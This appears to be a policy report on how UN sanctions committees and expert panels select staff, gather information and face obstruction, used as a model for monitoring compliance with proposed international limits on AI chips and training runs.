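# UN Security Council sanctions committees and panels of experts as models for monitoring compliance with AI agreements

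## What UN sanctions committees and expert panels do

A United Nations sanctions committee consists of all fifteen members of the Security Council and administers one set of UN sanctions. A panel of experts is a small group of specialists, hired for a fixed term, that investigates violations of those sanctions and reports to the committee and the Council. The Council has used committees since 1968 and panels, in roughly their present form, since the 1990s. Their record is relevant to the international agreements that researchers and campaign groups have proposed to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because any such agreement would need a way to identify violators, including those with strong reasons to hide their violations.

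### The Council's powers

The Council takes its authority from the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty. Under Chapter VII, it must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It can then choose measures short of armed force, including "complete or partial interruption of economic relations", and call on UN members to apply them (Article 41). These decisions are binding because all members agree under Article 25 (Chapter V) to accept and carry them out. A government that had no vote on an arms embargo, and dislikes it, must still stop its own firms from selling the arms.

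The UN Charter does not mention sanctions committees or panels. The legal basis for both is Article 29, which lets the Security Council establish whatever subsidiary organs it thinks necessary. The Council can also change or abolish them under the voting rule in Article 27, which requires nine of fifteen votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States).

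By April 2023 the Council had created 31 sanctions regimes, according to UN fact sheets (2023). Early regimes could cut off a whole economy, but every new one since 2004 has targeted particular people, firms or groups, most often with travel bans, asset freezes and arms embargoes. Their effectiveness is disputed. In a well-known study cited in Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023), Biersteker, Tourinho and Eckert judged that UN sanctions succeed in coercing a change of behaviour about 10 per cent of the time and in constraining the target a little over a quarter of the time. Constraint is the closer parallel to a limit on AI, which would aim to keep certain capabilities out of reach. The figures cover sanctions as a whole and do not isolate the panels' contribution.

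### States on the committee, individuals on the panel

A sanctions committee consists of diplomats who represent their governments, and its chair is usually an ambassador from one of the ten elected Council members. The committee asks states how they are applying the sanctions, considers alleged violations, grants exemptions and decides on listings. A listing adds a person, firm or ship to a UN sanctions list, which obliges every state to act against it. The committee decides by consensus, so any one member can block a decision.

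According to *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees* (Kapoor 2024), the UN Secretariat hires panel members as consultants rather than staff. They serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from any government. Their contracts are short, which is meant to protect their objectivity. Some panels go by other names, such as "group of experts" or "monitoring team". The panels are small. In 2023 the Sudan panel had five members, the North Korea panel eight, and the team covering Al-Qaida and the Taliban ten.

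Panels investigate and make recommendations to the committees, which make the decisions. A panel can suggest adding a trading company to the sanctions list, and its report may supply most of the evidence, but only the committee or the Council can add the company. Panels have no judicial powers and cannot subpoena witnesses or bank records.

In December 2023, eleven of the fourteen sanctions committees had an expert panel. The number had fallen to ten by Kapoor's count in June 2024 because the North Korea panel had ended.

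### A panel's year

In a resolution, the Council asks the Secretary-General to set up a panel, specifies its tasks, size and end date (typically about a year away), and places it under the committee's direction. The Secretariat draws up a list of candidates, and any committee member may object to a name without giving a reason. Once appointed, the experts write to governments and companies, travel to the region, interview people (including suspected violators) and search public databases.

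Panels report throughout their work. The Small Arms Survey's *UN sanctions and arms embargoes*, a short guide to these bodies, lists confidential monthly reports, a mid-term report and a final report. The reports describe cases of non-compliance and recommend ways to tighten the sanctions. The committee is then responsible for acting on them, but it often does little. Early accounts that Kapoor cites found that panel recommendations were typically not accepted, and in several more recent renewals the Council only took note of a panel's report.

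The reports can still have considerable effect outside the Council. In 2012 experts accused Rwanda of violating the arms embargo on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Union suspended aid to Rwanda. Prosecutors have used the reports too. In April 2017 a Dutch appeal court remarked that the defendant had appeared in the Sierra Leone panel's report of December 2000. These effects required an investigation and public findings, but no committee decision.

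At the end of the year, the Council votes on whether to renew the panel, and a permanent member can veto the renewal because it is a substantive decision. The sanctions and the panel can also expire on different dates. When the Council renewed its measures on the Central African Republic in July 2024, it extended most of the sanctions to 31 July 2025 and the panel to 31 August, according to Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Sanctions*. A month's gap is harmless. In other regimes, the sanctions have no end date but the panel needs a new vote every year. This works against monitoring, because the panel lapses if the vote fails while the sanctions stay in force.

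In the latest example, Russia and China vetoed a resolution on 17 September 2026 that would have extended the Iran panel for a year. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained. The sanctions themselves stayed in force, as the Associated Press reported in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). A panel does not have to depend on renewal votes. The drafters of an AI agreement could let monitoring continue until the parties voted to stop it.

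### From Rhodesia to Angola

The Council set up its first sanctions committee in May 1968 to oversee measures against Southern Rhodesia, where a white minority government had seized power. The committee worked from documents, examining the Secretary-General's reports and asking member states about trade that might amount to evasion. Later committees operated similarly and struggled to tell from New York whether anyone was complying with the sanctions.

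The Council turned to outside experts as early as 1963, but their job was to look for ways to resolve the situation in South Africa, and there were no UN sanctions committees yet for them to assist. The first body resembling a modern panel came in September 1995. It was a commission of inquiry of "five to ten impartial and internationally respected persons", instructed to investigate reported breaches of the arms embargo on Rwanda. According to one account that Kapoor cites, the embargo had been virtually unenforced before the commission began work.

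The Angola panel set the pattern for later expert panels. Since 1993 the Council had imposed sanctions on UNITA, a rebel movement that sold diamonds and bought arms and fuel abroad, with little visible result. In May 1999 Robert Fowler, the Canadian diplomat who chaired the Angola committee, wrote to the Council proposing two expert panels, each with six months to trace UNITA's arms, oil, diamonds and money. The Council agreed within days, and the two panels later merged into one of ten people. According to a later monitoring report in the archive of Global Policy Forum, the experts were to establish how the sanctions were being violated, who was violating them, and what could make them more effective. They also examined UNITA's bank accounts, its offices abroad and the travel of its senior officials (Human Rights Watch, 2000).

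The UN Security Council's *Report of the Panel of Experts on Violations of Security Council Sanctions* (2000), dated 10 March, ran to 54 pages and made 39 recommendations. Its force came from naming private companies and sitting heads of state as sanctions-breakers in a public document. Fowler presented it at an open Council meeting on 15 March. According to a UN press release (2000), the Council heard that day that without continued vigilance, UNITA's suppliers would "re-emerge from under the rocks once the spotlight shifted elsewhere".

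The states named in the report could respond at the same meeting. According to a press account preserved by Global Policy Forum, all denied the allegations or said the investigators had misunderstood or not listened. Almost all nevertheless promised to help close any loopholes that might exist, and the panel's members counted those promises as a success. Several African and European governments also attacked the panel's methods. Both reactions have followed panel reports ever since. Naming a government can get it to act even if it rejects the findings, but it also gives that government a reason to challenge the investigators' standards of proof.

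Panels for Sierra Leone, Liberia and Somalia soon followed. One commentator whom Kapoor quotes called the Angola panel a "blueprint" for them.

### Four cases

Four sanctions regimes supply most of the useful evidence, because in each the goods, money or technology at issue crossed borders through intermediaries.

- **Iraq.** Resolution 661 imposed comprehensive sanctions in August 1990, after Iraq occupied Kuwait, and created a committee to run them. The regime began years before the first panels, and its main interest lies in how the UN came to screen dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and weapons uses, before they were shipped.
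- **North Korea.** Resolution 1718 established the committee in 2006, the year of the country's first nuclear test, and resolution 1874 added the panel in 2009. A Russian veto in March 2024 ended the panel and left the sanctions in place.
- **Iran.** Resolution 1737 created the committee in 2006 and resolution 1929 the panel in 2010; the committee became defunct after the 2015 nuclear agreement. Both returned on paper in September 2025, but a year later the committee had no chair, as The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported, and the panel had no members. Its mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).
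- **Libya.** Resolution 1970 imposed an arms embargo, an asset freeze and a travel ban in February 2011, in response to the government's violence against protesters. Resolution 1973 created the panel the following month.

### What an AI agreement would need checked

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Operators usually install these chips by the thousand in data centres. A training run is the computation that produces a model from data, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a training run.

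*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of the field, found that most proposals for international AI agreements rely on thresholds for training computation. The reasoning is that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and greater capability can bring greater risk. Computation also depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, which makes it easier to detect and count than data or algorithms. The proposed thresholds vary widely. Miotti and Wasil suggest 10^21 FLOP, Bilge 10^23, Trager and colleagues 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25.

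The choice of threshold would determine what kind of monitor the agreement needed. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A run of 10^25 FLOP would then occupy 10,000 such chips for about 29 days, while a run of 10^21 would occupy one chip for the same time. A monitor could concentrate on large installations at the higher threshold, but at the lower one every unaccounted-for chip would matter, and its main work would be tracing small shipments of the sort that sanctions panels trace.

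The threshold would also change over time, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Most proposals therefore provide for revision. Miotti and Wasil would revise the threshold at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler as often as every couple of months. Researchers disagree about which computation to count. Some would include only the main training phase, while others would add the computation spent on improving or running the model afterwards. The parties would have to settle what counts before a monitor could call a training run a violation.

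Monitors would need to check who buys AI chips, through whom, and who ends up using them. This is fairly close to the work of a sanctions panel. They would also need to check whether anyone runs training above the agreed threshold, which happens inside a building, on chips the owner may hold legally.

No binding international limit on AI chips or training runs was in force when Scholefield and colleagues compared proposals in March 2025. They noted that many existing initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", but it is the law of one bloc and attaches duties to such models without capping them. Governments took up AI in more forums during 2025 and agreed to create a UN scientific panel on it. Even so, much of the discussion about AI and international security remained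 exploratory, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). On this evidence, a binding limit is still a proposal, and the sanctions bodies can serve only as an analogy for how someone might monitor one.

The analogy between UN sanctions and AI agreements is weak in at least one respect. The Council imposes sanctions on targets that have not agreed to them and are not normally permanent members. An AI agreement would bind the states that joined it, and it would achieve little without the United States and China, which both hold a veto. A panel answering to the Council would thus have to investigate two of the five governments able to end its mandate. For example, Russia had reportedly conducted military activities in Mali when it proposed dissolving the Mali panel in August 2023. After the Council refused, Russia vetoed the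 renewal of the whole sanctions regime.

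## Who sits on a panel and what they know

Governments can shape a panel before it opens an investigation, because they have a say in who joins it. The UN's selection rules and terms of employment also affect which specialists apply.

### From vacancy notice to appointment

The Council's resolution usually does not specify the experts' fields. According to Kapoor, the Security Council Affairs Division, the part of the UN Secretariat that supports panels, decides them in consultation with Council members. The Division keeps a roster of candidates, who can apply directly or be recommended by governments, universities and non-governmental organisations. It also writes to governments asking for names. The United Nations' *Consultants and individual contractors* (2025), which covers panel members, requires it to advertise any post lasting more than six months for at least seven working days. Many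 of the experts interviewed for *Monitoring UN Arms Embargoes* (LeBrun and Rigual, 2016), a Small Arms Survey study, had come from outside the roster, some by word of mouth.

Secretariat staff interview the shortlisted candidates, check their references and send a proposed slate to the sanctions committee. The committee uses a no-objection procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a member objects before a deadline. One of Kapoor's interviewees said that objections usually come from the permanent members. If nobody objects, the Secretary-General appoints the experts, chooses one of them as coordinator and informs the Council's president. Objections can leave a panel empty, as happened in 2026 with the eight nominees for the Iran panel.

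The *Compendium* of a 2015 UN sanctions review, sponsored by five governments, records that some experts thought the interviewers unqualified to judge candidates' expertise and wanted the committees to play a larger part in selection. Some governments, however, thought the permanent members already had too much influence over it. Unqualified interviewers would be a bigger problem for an AI agreement, since a board of political officers could not easily tell a strong chip designer from a weak one. The agreement's drafters could have a technical board conduct the interviews and require governments to give reasons for any objection.

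Hiring also cuts into the time for investigation. The Secretariat cannot finish hiring until the Council has authorised the panel, and the panel's end date is fixed. LeBrun and Rigual's interviewees said that a one-year mandate sometimes left only seven or eight months to investigate.

### The consultant's contract

A 2026 vacancy notice for the Sudan panel, the United Nations' *Regional Issues Expert*, offered an initial term of 12 months, provided that the mandate was renewed and the budget approved. Experts who want to stay on must interview again. The United Nations' *Policy Guidelines for the recruitment and administration of Consultants Serving as Experts* (2023) cap service at five years, after which an expert must spend at least six months away.

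The United Nations' *Fee ranges for international consultants and individual contractors* (2025) lists monthly fees from $3,956 at the bottom of the lowest level to $17,719 at the top of the highest. An expert's level depends on their qualifications and the complexity of the work, and the UN's general principle is to pay the minimum that will secure the services. Members of the same panel reportedly receive different fees even when their experience is comparable. An expert who has to move to New York can receive another $6,600 a month for living costs.

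Panel members get no paid leave, although they may take up to 15 working days off a year without losing their fee. They have no UN medical insurance and fly economy class. They have immunity from arrest and from legal action over what they say and write for the panel, which is valuable because they accuse companies of breaking the law.

Several of LeBrun and Rigual's interviewees thought that the pay, the lack of benefits and the short notice of renewal deterred senior specialists. The Secretariat has denied that it struggles to attract qualified people, noting that its panels were fully staffed. Both accounts may be right, because panels can fill every post even if the best candidates don't apply.

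Short contracts are meant to protect experts' objectivity, but they also give a government whose firms appear in an expert's report a yearly chance to block that expert's reappointment. LeBrun and Rigual's interviewees described such retaliation. A non-renewable term of four or five years would remove that threat. The rules on conflicts of interest are also weak. The Secretariat is supposed to consider potential conflicts when it selects an expert, but one of Kapoor's interviewees said that serving experts may choose whether to step aside, even when a case involves their own country.

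### Three panels and their specialists

The North Korea panel had seven members in 2012. *DPRK Panel of Experts* (Lewis, 2012) lists their fields as regional questions, nuclear issues, missile technology, weapons proliferation, finance, customs, and export control. By April 2018 the panel had eight members, including specialists in air and maritime transport, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet*.

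The revived Iran panel was to have up to eight experts, according to *Nuclear issues and other technologies expert*, a vacancy notice from the UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (UN DPPA) in early 2026. UN DPPA also advertised for a *Missile issues and other technologies expert*, an *Arms control and non-proliferation policy expert*, a *Maritime transport expert*, an *Export control expert*, a *Customs expert* and a *Finance expert*. For the export control, customs and finance posts, it asked for at least ten years' relevant experience.

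The Libya panel has six members, according to a United Nations vacancy notice. Applicants for its armed groups post, open in February 2026, could have degrees in subjects from accountancy to journalism (UN DPPA, *Armed Groups*). Panels that deal with armed conflicts typically combine expertise in weapons, armed groups, finance, humanitarian law, transport and regional politics. This expertise suits investigations into evasion of an arms embargo or asset freeze, while the expertise on the North Korea and Iran panels suits investigations into purchases of weapons technology. An AI panel could copy the finance, customs and transport posts from either kind of panel.

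### Seats for the permanent members

All seven members of the 2012 North Korea panel came from the five permanent members, Japan or South Korea. Kapoor traces the permanent members' seats to an "informal understanding" reached while diplomats negotiated resolution 1874 in 2009. Other governments resented the arrangement. Mexico and Costa Rica held up the selection because it included no Latin American, and won support from Burkina Faso, Libya and Uganda. They gave way in return for a promised Latin American seat on the Sudan panel, but as far as Lewis could tell in 2012, they had not received it. A South African held the eighth seat on the North Korea panel in 2018.

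The permanent members' seats on the Iran panel followed a wider custom. One of Kapoor's interviewees said that permanent members always have nationals on the non-proliferation panels, which deal with the spread of nuclear and similar weapons. The Iran and North Korea panels also attracted the most interest from Council members, which exposed the panels to the politics of the time, according to NK News' *How the UN Panel of Experts on the DPRK compares*. The permanent members' seats rest on political agreement rather than on the UN's written guidelines, which make competence and merit the primary considerations.

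Nationality matters more when a panel needs unanimity. Eric Penton-Voak, a British former coordinator of the North Korea panel, wrote in a 2024 essay for the website 38 North, *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime*, that the panel could publish nothing unless every expert agreed. A Russian or Chinese member could keep an entire investigation out of a report, or have colleagues remove a finding to save the rest. Governments then became less willing to share intelligence, because these objections kept the panel from using the best of it.

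Panels don't have to require unanimity, and members have sometimes disagreed about whether to do so or accept a large majority. Members can also record their disagreement without deleting the finding. The Chinese expert did this in 2021 by adding dissenting footnotes to a North Korea report, which *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024) called highly unusual. If an AI panel required unanimity, an American or Chinese member could remove any finding about a company from their own country. The panel could instead let six of its eight members adopt a finding and print the others' objections beside it.

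### Former officials and Western information

Penton-Voak also objected that governments put forward diplomats and other fairly senior former officials for the North Korea panel, which drew its members from a fixed group of countries. He thought it needed trained investigators of any nationality. He added that its computer systems were too old for even basic analysis.

Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, complained that the panel relied on Western information. Penton-Voak conceded this, but replied that the panel corroborated what it received and had repeatedly asked Russia and China for their own information, which neither supplied. He was defending his own work, so his reply is not neutral evidence. Green and colleagues, writing for the International Crisis Group, found that most states accepted the panel's reports as broadly impartial and reliable.

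The complaint also covers the panel's staff. In 2023 Russia and China clashed with the United States, the United Kingdom and France over the role of a British expert, which delayed the panel's continuation. Five of the eight members in 2018 came from the United States or its treaty allies. Kapoor also cites a report that American officials briefed the panel on how to do its work and left out the Russian and Chinese members. All this gave Russia and China a reasonable basis for distrust, though it does not make any particular finding false.

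LeBrun and Rigual's study partly tests both sets of complaints. They interviewed 17 current and former panel members, 12 of them arms specialists, mostly in the second half of 2015. Asked to rank five problems, the experts put recruitment first and obstacles to investigation second. Several said that investigative, diplomatic and teamwork skills mattered most, and that people could learn some of the technical knowledge on the job. This supports Penton-Voak's call for investigators, but it also suggests that former diplomats have useful skills. A few interviewees added that the need for national, regional and gender balance shrank an already small pool of candidates.

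The study also supports his complaint about computing. Experts had to be in New York to upload files to their old database. Its replacement allowed remote access but could not help them find patterns among weapons, sellers and shipments. The experts also could not install some specialist software on their own computers.

There is less evidence on Western influence. One interviewee said some governments deal with panels to target particular groups, which fits the worry about selective information. But LeBrun and Rigual kept their interviewees anonymous. They also left out sanctions with a nuclear component, so their findings do not directly cover the North Korea or Iran panels.

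### The skills an AI panel would need

An AI panel would need people who understand how companies make and sell AI chips, and people who understand how developers use them.

| Skill | Use to the panel | Who has it | Likely conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and packaging (joining processors and memory into one unit) | Judging whether a chip falls under the agreement and whether someone has altered it | Engineers at designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and manufacturers such as TSMC | Company shares; access to a rival's secrets |
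| Server supply chains | Following chips through assemblers, distributors and resellers | Logistics and compliance staff at server makers and distributors | Past dealings with firms under investigation |
| Data centre engineering | Estimating how many chips a site's power, cooling and networks could support | Staff of cloud companies and their contractors | Hopes of returning to one of a few large employers |
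| Training methods | Estimating the FLOP in a training run and recognising attempts to split or disguise it | Researchers at AI developers, universities and government institutes | Shares in a developer; an interest in where the compute threshold falls |
| Export controls | Checking licences, customs codes and claims about the end user | Officials, trade lawyers and company compliance staff | Loyalty to the government that wrote the controls |

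Appointing export control specialists would revive Russia and China's complaint. The United States has led efforts to restrict sales of AI chips to China, so many of the people with the most relevant experience have enforced US rules against China, and both countries are likely parties to an AI agreement. UN panels are also open only to citizens of member states, and Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, is not a member. An AI agreement that copied this rule could exclude some of the best-qualified chip engineers.

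The UN's standard job description would not attract many of these people because it requires prolonged field experience in post-conflict or similar settings and excellent knowledge of Microsoft Office. The Secretariat adapts the description for each panel and could drop such requirements, but it would still have to compete on pay. The top consultant fee is about $213,000 a year, and senior engineers at leading chip and AI companies can earn several times that, including shares.

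Eight people would also have little time. If each had seven or eight months a year for investigation, the panel would have 56 to 64 months in total, or about five years of one person's work. Some of that would go to coordination, which one of LeBrun and Rigual's interviewees estimated can take 40 per cent or more of a coordinator's time. With five fields and eight seats, at least two fields would each depend on one person. Several former members of the North Korea panel, for example, told NK News that one vacancy threatened to seriously undercut its work on financial networks.

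An experienced investigator could learn on the job to read server invoices and chip serial numbers, much as arms experts learn to identify rifles. But working out whether a data centre has carried out a prohibited training run takes practical experience, and training methods can change during a contract. Eight people on one-year contracts could therefore investigate selected cases of chip smuggling, as the North Korea panel investigated selected shipments, but not also monitor training in the world's large data centres.

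A better panel would combine a core of investigators on longer contracts with specialists it could call on for particular questions. The UN's guidelines already allow other consultants to support panels. All of them could declare their shares and former employers and stand aside from cases that concerned either. Penton-Voak suggested that experts should probably also stand aside from investigations into their own countries. That would make an AI panel's investigations harder to staff, because much of the relevant expertise is in the United States and China, and so are many of the companies it would need to investigate.

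## How panels get information without power to compel it

A panel can ask for information, but it cannot summon a witness, demand a document or enter a building uninvited. Kapoor notes that panels write letters, travel, interview people and cooperate with bodies such as Interpol and the World Customs Organization. They also use some commercial data. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen had satellite images that the UN bought from private companies, along with commercial databases of ship and aircraft movements and mobile phone records, according to its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025). But several experts told LeBrun and Rigual that they could not use their budgets to gain access to information, something an intelligence unit could normally do.

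### The duty to cooperate

The Council uses firmer language for sanctions than for cooperation with the panels that monitor them. When it "decides" that states shall freeze an account or stop an arms shipment, they must do so. For the North Korea panel, according to the United Nations, the Council "urged" all states to cooperate fully, in particular by supplying any information they had about how the sanctions were working. It "encouraged" them to answer the panel's questions promptly and to invite it to visit. Neither verb normally creates a legal duty, so a government could ignore the panel's letters without breaching the resolution.

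The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) uses "called upon" for the request to supply information under resolution 2509. The legal force of that phrase is uncertain. In its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice said that whether a resolution binds states depends on its wording, the discussions that led to it and the Charter provisions it invokes.

The penalty for not answering a panel is mild. The Yemen panel says it considers whether a failure to provide information is serious enough to report to the committee as non-compliance. The committee would then need consensus to act. LeBrun and Rigual's interviewees said that obstruction by the states under sanctions typically had no consequences.

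### An unanswered letter

To make a formal request, the panel's coordinator signs a letter, which the UN Secretariat sends to the government, company or person concerned. In 2020 the Sudanese authorities announced three times that they had arrested people allegedly going to work as mercenaries in Libya, at least 820 in total. The Libya panel asked Sudan how these people were recruited, what routes they took and who had arranged their journeys. Sudan did not answer these questions, or any of the six letters the panel sent it under that year's mandate. The panel could only report that it did not know whether those arrested were migrants, victims of smugglers or fighters.

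Sometimes a panel can find another source. The same report covers Black Shield, a security company in the United Arab Emirates that recruited 611 Sudanese men under false pretences. The panel interviewed recruits and obtained a sample contract, a visa and a video that one of them had secretly filmed in a military camp. It then located the camp on satellite images. It found that 276 of the men had flown to Libya without knowing where they were going. These men had a grievance and had gone home, so they could talk. To learn about the 820, the panel needed help from the government that had arrested them.

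Requests for access can also fail. The Houthi authorities did not let the Yemen panel into their territory, and the panel never established official contact with them. In July 2025 it did reach government-held Aden and Ta'izz, where it inspected seized goods. A liaison officer for the eastern forces in Libya joined a video call with the Libya panel in May 2020. Two months later he told the panel that a committee was replacing him, but nobody gave the panel the committee's contact details.

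The UN itself can also obstruct a panel's work. One of LeBrun and Rigual's interviewees described a sanctions committee that wanted an investigation to cover only non-state groups. When the experts found leads that implicated government officials, they lost authorisation and support for the necessary travel. Other experts said that peacekeepers had stopped panel staff from photographing weapons, although some peacekeeping missions supplied much of a panel's data on ammunition.

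### How often states and companies reply

Panels often publish the number of letters they sent and the replies they received. The North Korea figure below comes from Kapoor, who cites the panel's 2016 report. The other figures come from the annexes to the Libya and Yemen reports.

| Panel | Period or report | States: letters answered | Companies: letters answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 2016 report | About 60% | No figure |
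| Libya | February 2020 to February 2021 | 117 of 205 (57%) | 62 of 116 (53%) |
| Yemen | To August 2025 | 29 of 77 (38%) | 3 of 3 |

The Libya total for states includes a reply from Italy that the UN Panel of Experts on Libya added in a correction. The Libya total for companies includes one law firm in the United Arab Emirates that answered 12 of 15 letters. Without that firm, the response rate for companies falls to 50 of 101.

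The data are too sparse to calculate a response rate for banks. The Libya table appears to list only two banks. ABC Bank answered both letters it was sent, and BNP Libya did not answer the one it was sent. Neither panel counted ship registries separately. Questions about a ship often go to the government of the country whose flag it flies, but the tables do not give the subject of each letter.

The parties under investigation were among the least responsive. Libya's government answered 6 of 26 letters, and the forces of Khalifa Haftar, who controlled eastern Libya, answered none of 4. The Houthi foreign ministry answered none of 6. Among the foreign governments involved in Libya's war, Türkiye answered 3 of 11 and the United Arab Emirates 9 of 18. Kazakhstan, by contrast, answered all 8.

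Political alignment does not reliably predict who will answer a panel's letters. By the Yemen panel's deadline, Russia and Iran had each answered both letters the panel sent them, and the United States had answered two of four. France and China had each received two letters and answered neither, and the UN's humanitarian office had not answered the one it received.

These counts also include useless replies. Penton-Voak wrote in 38 North that neither sanctions evaders nor the states helping them "ever responded helpfully or constructively" to a request during his time on the North Korea panel. Some of LeBrun and Rigual's interviewees found that even when governments under sanctions cooperated, poor record-keeping limited the value of what they provided. A panel can therefore learn less than its response rate suggests, and it tends to learn little from evaders and the states helping them,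 whose information it needs most.

### Intelligence from governments

Many of the North Korea panel's investigations began with intelligence from a government, which first removed details that could expose its sources or methods. The panel treated this intelligence as a lead and looked for other evidence to corroborate it before publishing. According to Penton-Voak, governments grew less willing to share such intelligence as Russian and Chinese experts blocked its use.

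Weak security may also deter sources from sharing information. Kapoor cites reports that some panels' systems are so unsophisticated that sources may not want to trust them with sensitive information. Some committees, including the one for North Korea, also instruct panels in their guidelines to store information in a database that the committee can open. A government deciding what to give the panel has to consider that fourteen other governments might see it.

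An AI panel would have serious difficulty getting sensitive information from governments and companies. The United States and China probably know more than anyone else about each other's largest data centres, but each would be reluctant to reveal how it knows. Companies would similarly worry about sharing their customer lists. A separate archive, open only to the panel's investigators, would make both governments and companies more willing to share. The political body above the panel could see the findings and ask to examine particular evidence, but would not have access to everything.

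Such an archive would not solve the problem of selective disclosure, because governments would still choose which leads to offer. Corroborating those leads would not reveal any that governments withheld.

### Murder, arrest and immunity

Investigating for a panel can be dangerous. In March 2017, armed men murdered two members of the Congo panel, Michael Sharp and Zaida Catalán, who were investigating violence in the Kasai region. A UN board of inquiry attributed the killings to militia members, which some observers considered an inadequate response, according to Kapoor. Before the murders, some experts had told LeBrun and Rigual that they received death threats but no protection, and others had said that states under sanctions sometimes detained panel members.

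A 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities gives the experts immunity from arrest and legal action, protects their baggage from seizure, and makes their documents inviolable. This protection exists for the UN's benefit, and the Secretary-General must waive it if it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. Officials carry a UN travel document, but experts receive only a certificate stating that they are travelling on UN business.

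Tunisia tested panel members' immunity on 26 March 2019, when its police arrested Moncef Kartas, a dual Tunisian and German national on the Libya panel, at Tunis airport on suspicion of spying. The evidence reportedly included a radio receiver that picks up signals from aircraft, which is useful for spotting arms flights. The UN said he had immunity and asked Tunisia to release him and drop the charges. Tunisian officials maintained that immunity did not cover the alleged acts because they were not part of his UN work. A court released him in May after almost two months in detention.

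The dispute was over who decides whether an act belongs to an expert's mission. If the host state can decide, it can detain an expert first and argue about immunity later. An AI panel would probably send fewer people into war zones than the Congo panel did, but its members would face the same risk of detention as Kartas. Measuring a data centre's power supply, or asking an engineer how many chips it contains, could easily look like espionage. An AI agreement could list the equipment that experts may carry and require a state to release a detained expert while the two sides settle any dispute about immunity.

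Immunity from lawsuits would also matter for an AI panel, because some of the companies it might accuse are among the richest in the world. Penton-Voak thought that UN status had largely shielded the North Korea panel from sanctions evaders' commercial lawyers, and that a body outside the UN would need expensive legal help.

### Who holds the records an AI panel would need

Six kinds of company hold most of the records that would help a panel follow AI chips and detect large training runs.

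| Record holder | Useful records | Main obstacles to sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers, such as Nvidia and Huawei | Sales by customer, serial numbers, repair requests | Customer contracts; sales data that would help rivals |
| Foundries, which manufacture the chips, such as TSMC and SMIC | Numbers of chips made for each designer | Designers' trade secrets; national security rules |
| Server makers, such as Dell and Supermicro | The chips in each server and its delivery address | Customer contracts |
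| Distributors and resellers | Invoices, shipping papers, declarations about the end user | Customer contracts; fear of incriminating themselves |
| Cloud firms, such as Amazon and Alibaba | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Privacy law; customer contracts |
| Power utilities | A site's electricity use and requests for new connections | Customer confidentiality; infrastructure security rules |

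No single record holder could tell the panel everything about a site. A site with 10,000 chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling, would need 14 megawatts. Its utility would notice a load of that size but could not tell whether the chips were training a model, running one for customers or doing something unrelated to AI. The cloud firm might know, and the server maker could confirm how many chips it had delivered.

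The panel would often have to trace a chip from its designer through a server maker and a distributor to a reseller. If each company independently answered requests at the Libya panel's 53 per cent response rate, all four would answer in only about 8 per cent of cases. A panel could sometimes work around a gap by starting from both ends of the chain, but one gap can be enough for a dishonest reseller to avoid detection.

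Some laws would limit what companies and governments could tell a panel. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since 2021, forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether an international panel would count as such a body, but a cautious Chinese company would ask its government before answering. In Europe, data protection law would limit what a cloud firm could reveal about individual customers. American law generally treats export licence applications as confidential, so the US government could not freely pass on what chip exporters had told it.

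Taiwan is not in the UN, so a UN panel cannot send its government the usual letter. A panel can still write to Taiwanese companies. The Libya panel sent three letters to CPC Corporation, a Taiwanese oil company, and received one reply. TSMC's records would be central to an AI panel's work, so the agreement would need a more dependable way to get them than letters.

Ordinary contracts may cause more trouble than any of these laws. Confidentiality clauses usually make an exception for disclosures required by law, but a panel's letter is only a request, so a company that answers it may be in breach of contract. The parties to an AI agreement could remove this obstacle by passing national laws that require companies to keep certain records and give them to the panel.

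### Why companies answer

Companies have often responded to panels without being legally required to. Penton-Voak found the commercial world "eager to take action on every detail" in the North Korea panel's reports. Banks, insurers and corporate compliance departments used the company names, ship names and bank account details to act against sanctions evaders. Experts told LeBrun and Rigual that panels' work had also led authorities to revoke transport companies' operating licences. A company that expects to appear in a report may therefore want to give its side first.

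Companies that care about their reputations do not always reply to a panel. Toyota and Mitsubishi Motors answered the Libya panel's letters in 2020 and 2021, but Nissan, Maersk and the French defence company Thales had not answered by the time the panel reported. The North Korea panel's experience suggests that companies are more helpful when they can act against someone else's violation than when a panel is accusing them.

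Some companies would have reason to help an AI panel investigate smuggling. A chip designer whose products had reached a forbidden buyer through a reseller could help identify the reseller and present itself as the injured party. It would have less reason to help if its own sales staff had ignored warning signs. Large cloud firms would be in a more awkward position because several also train their own models, so the panel might be asking the same company for evidence about its customers and about itself.

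Companies could also agree in advance to cooperate. A chip designer could require buyers of large orders to agree in the sales contract to let the panel see delivery and resale records. It could then refuse further sales to a buyer who withheld them. That would give the panel some leverage over companies that depend on new chips, but none over a buyer who already had enough.

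## Tracing parts in seized weapons, and tracing AI chips

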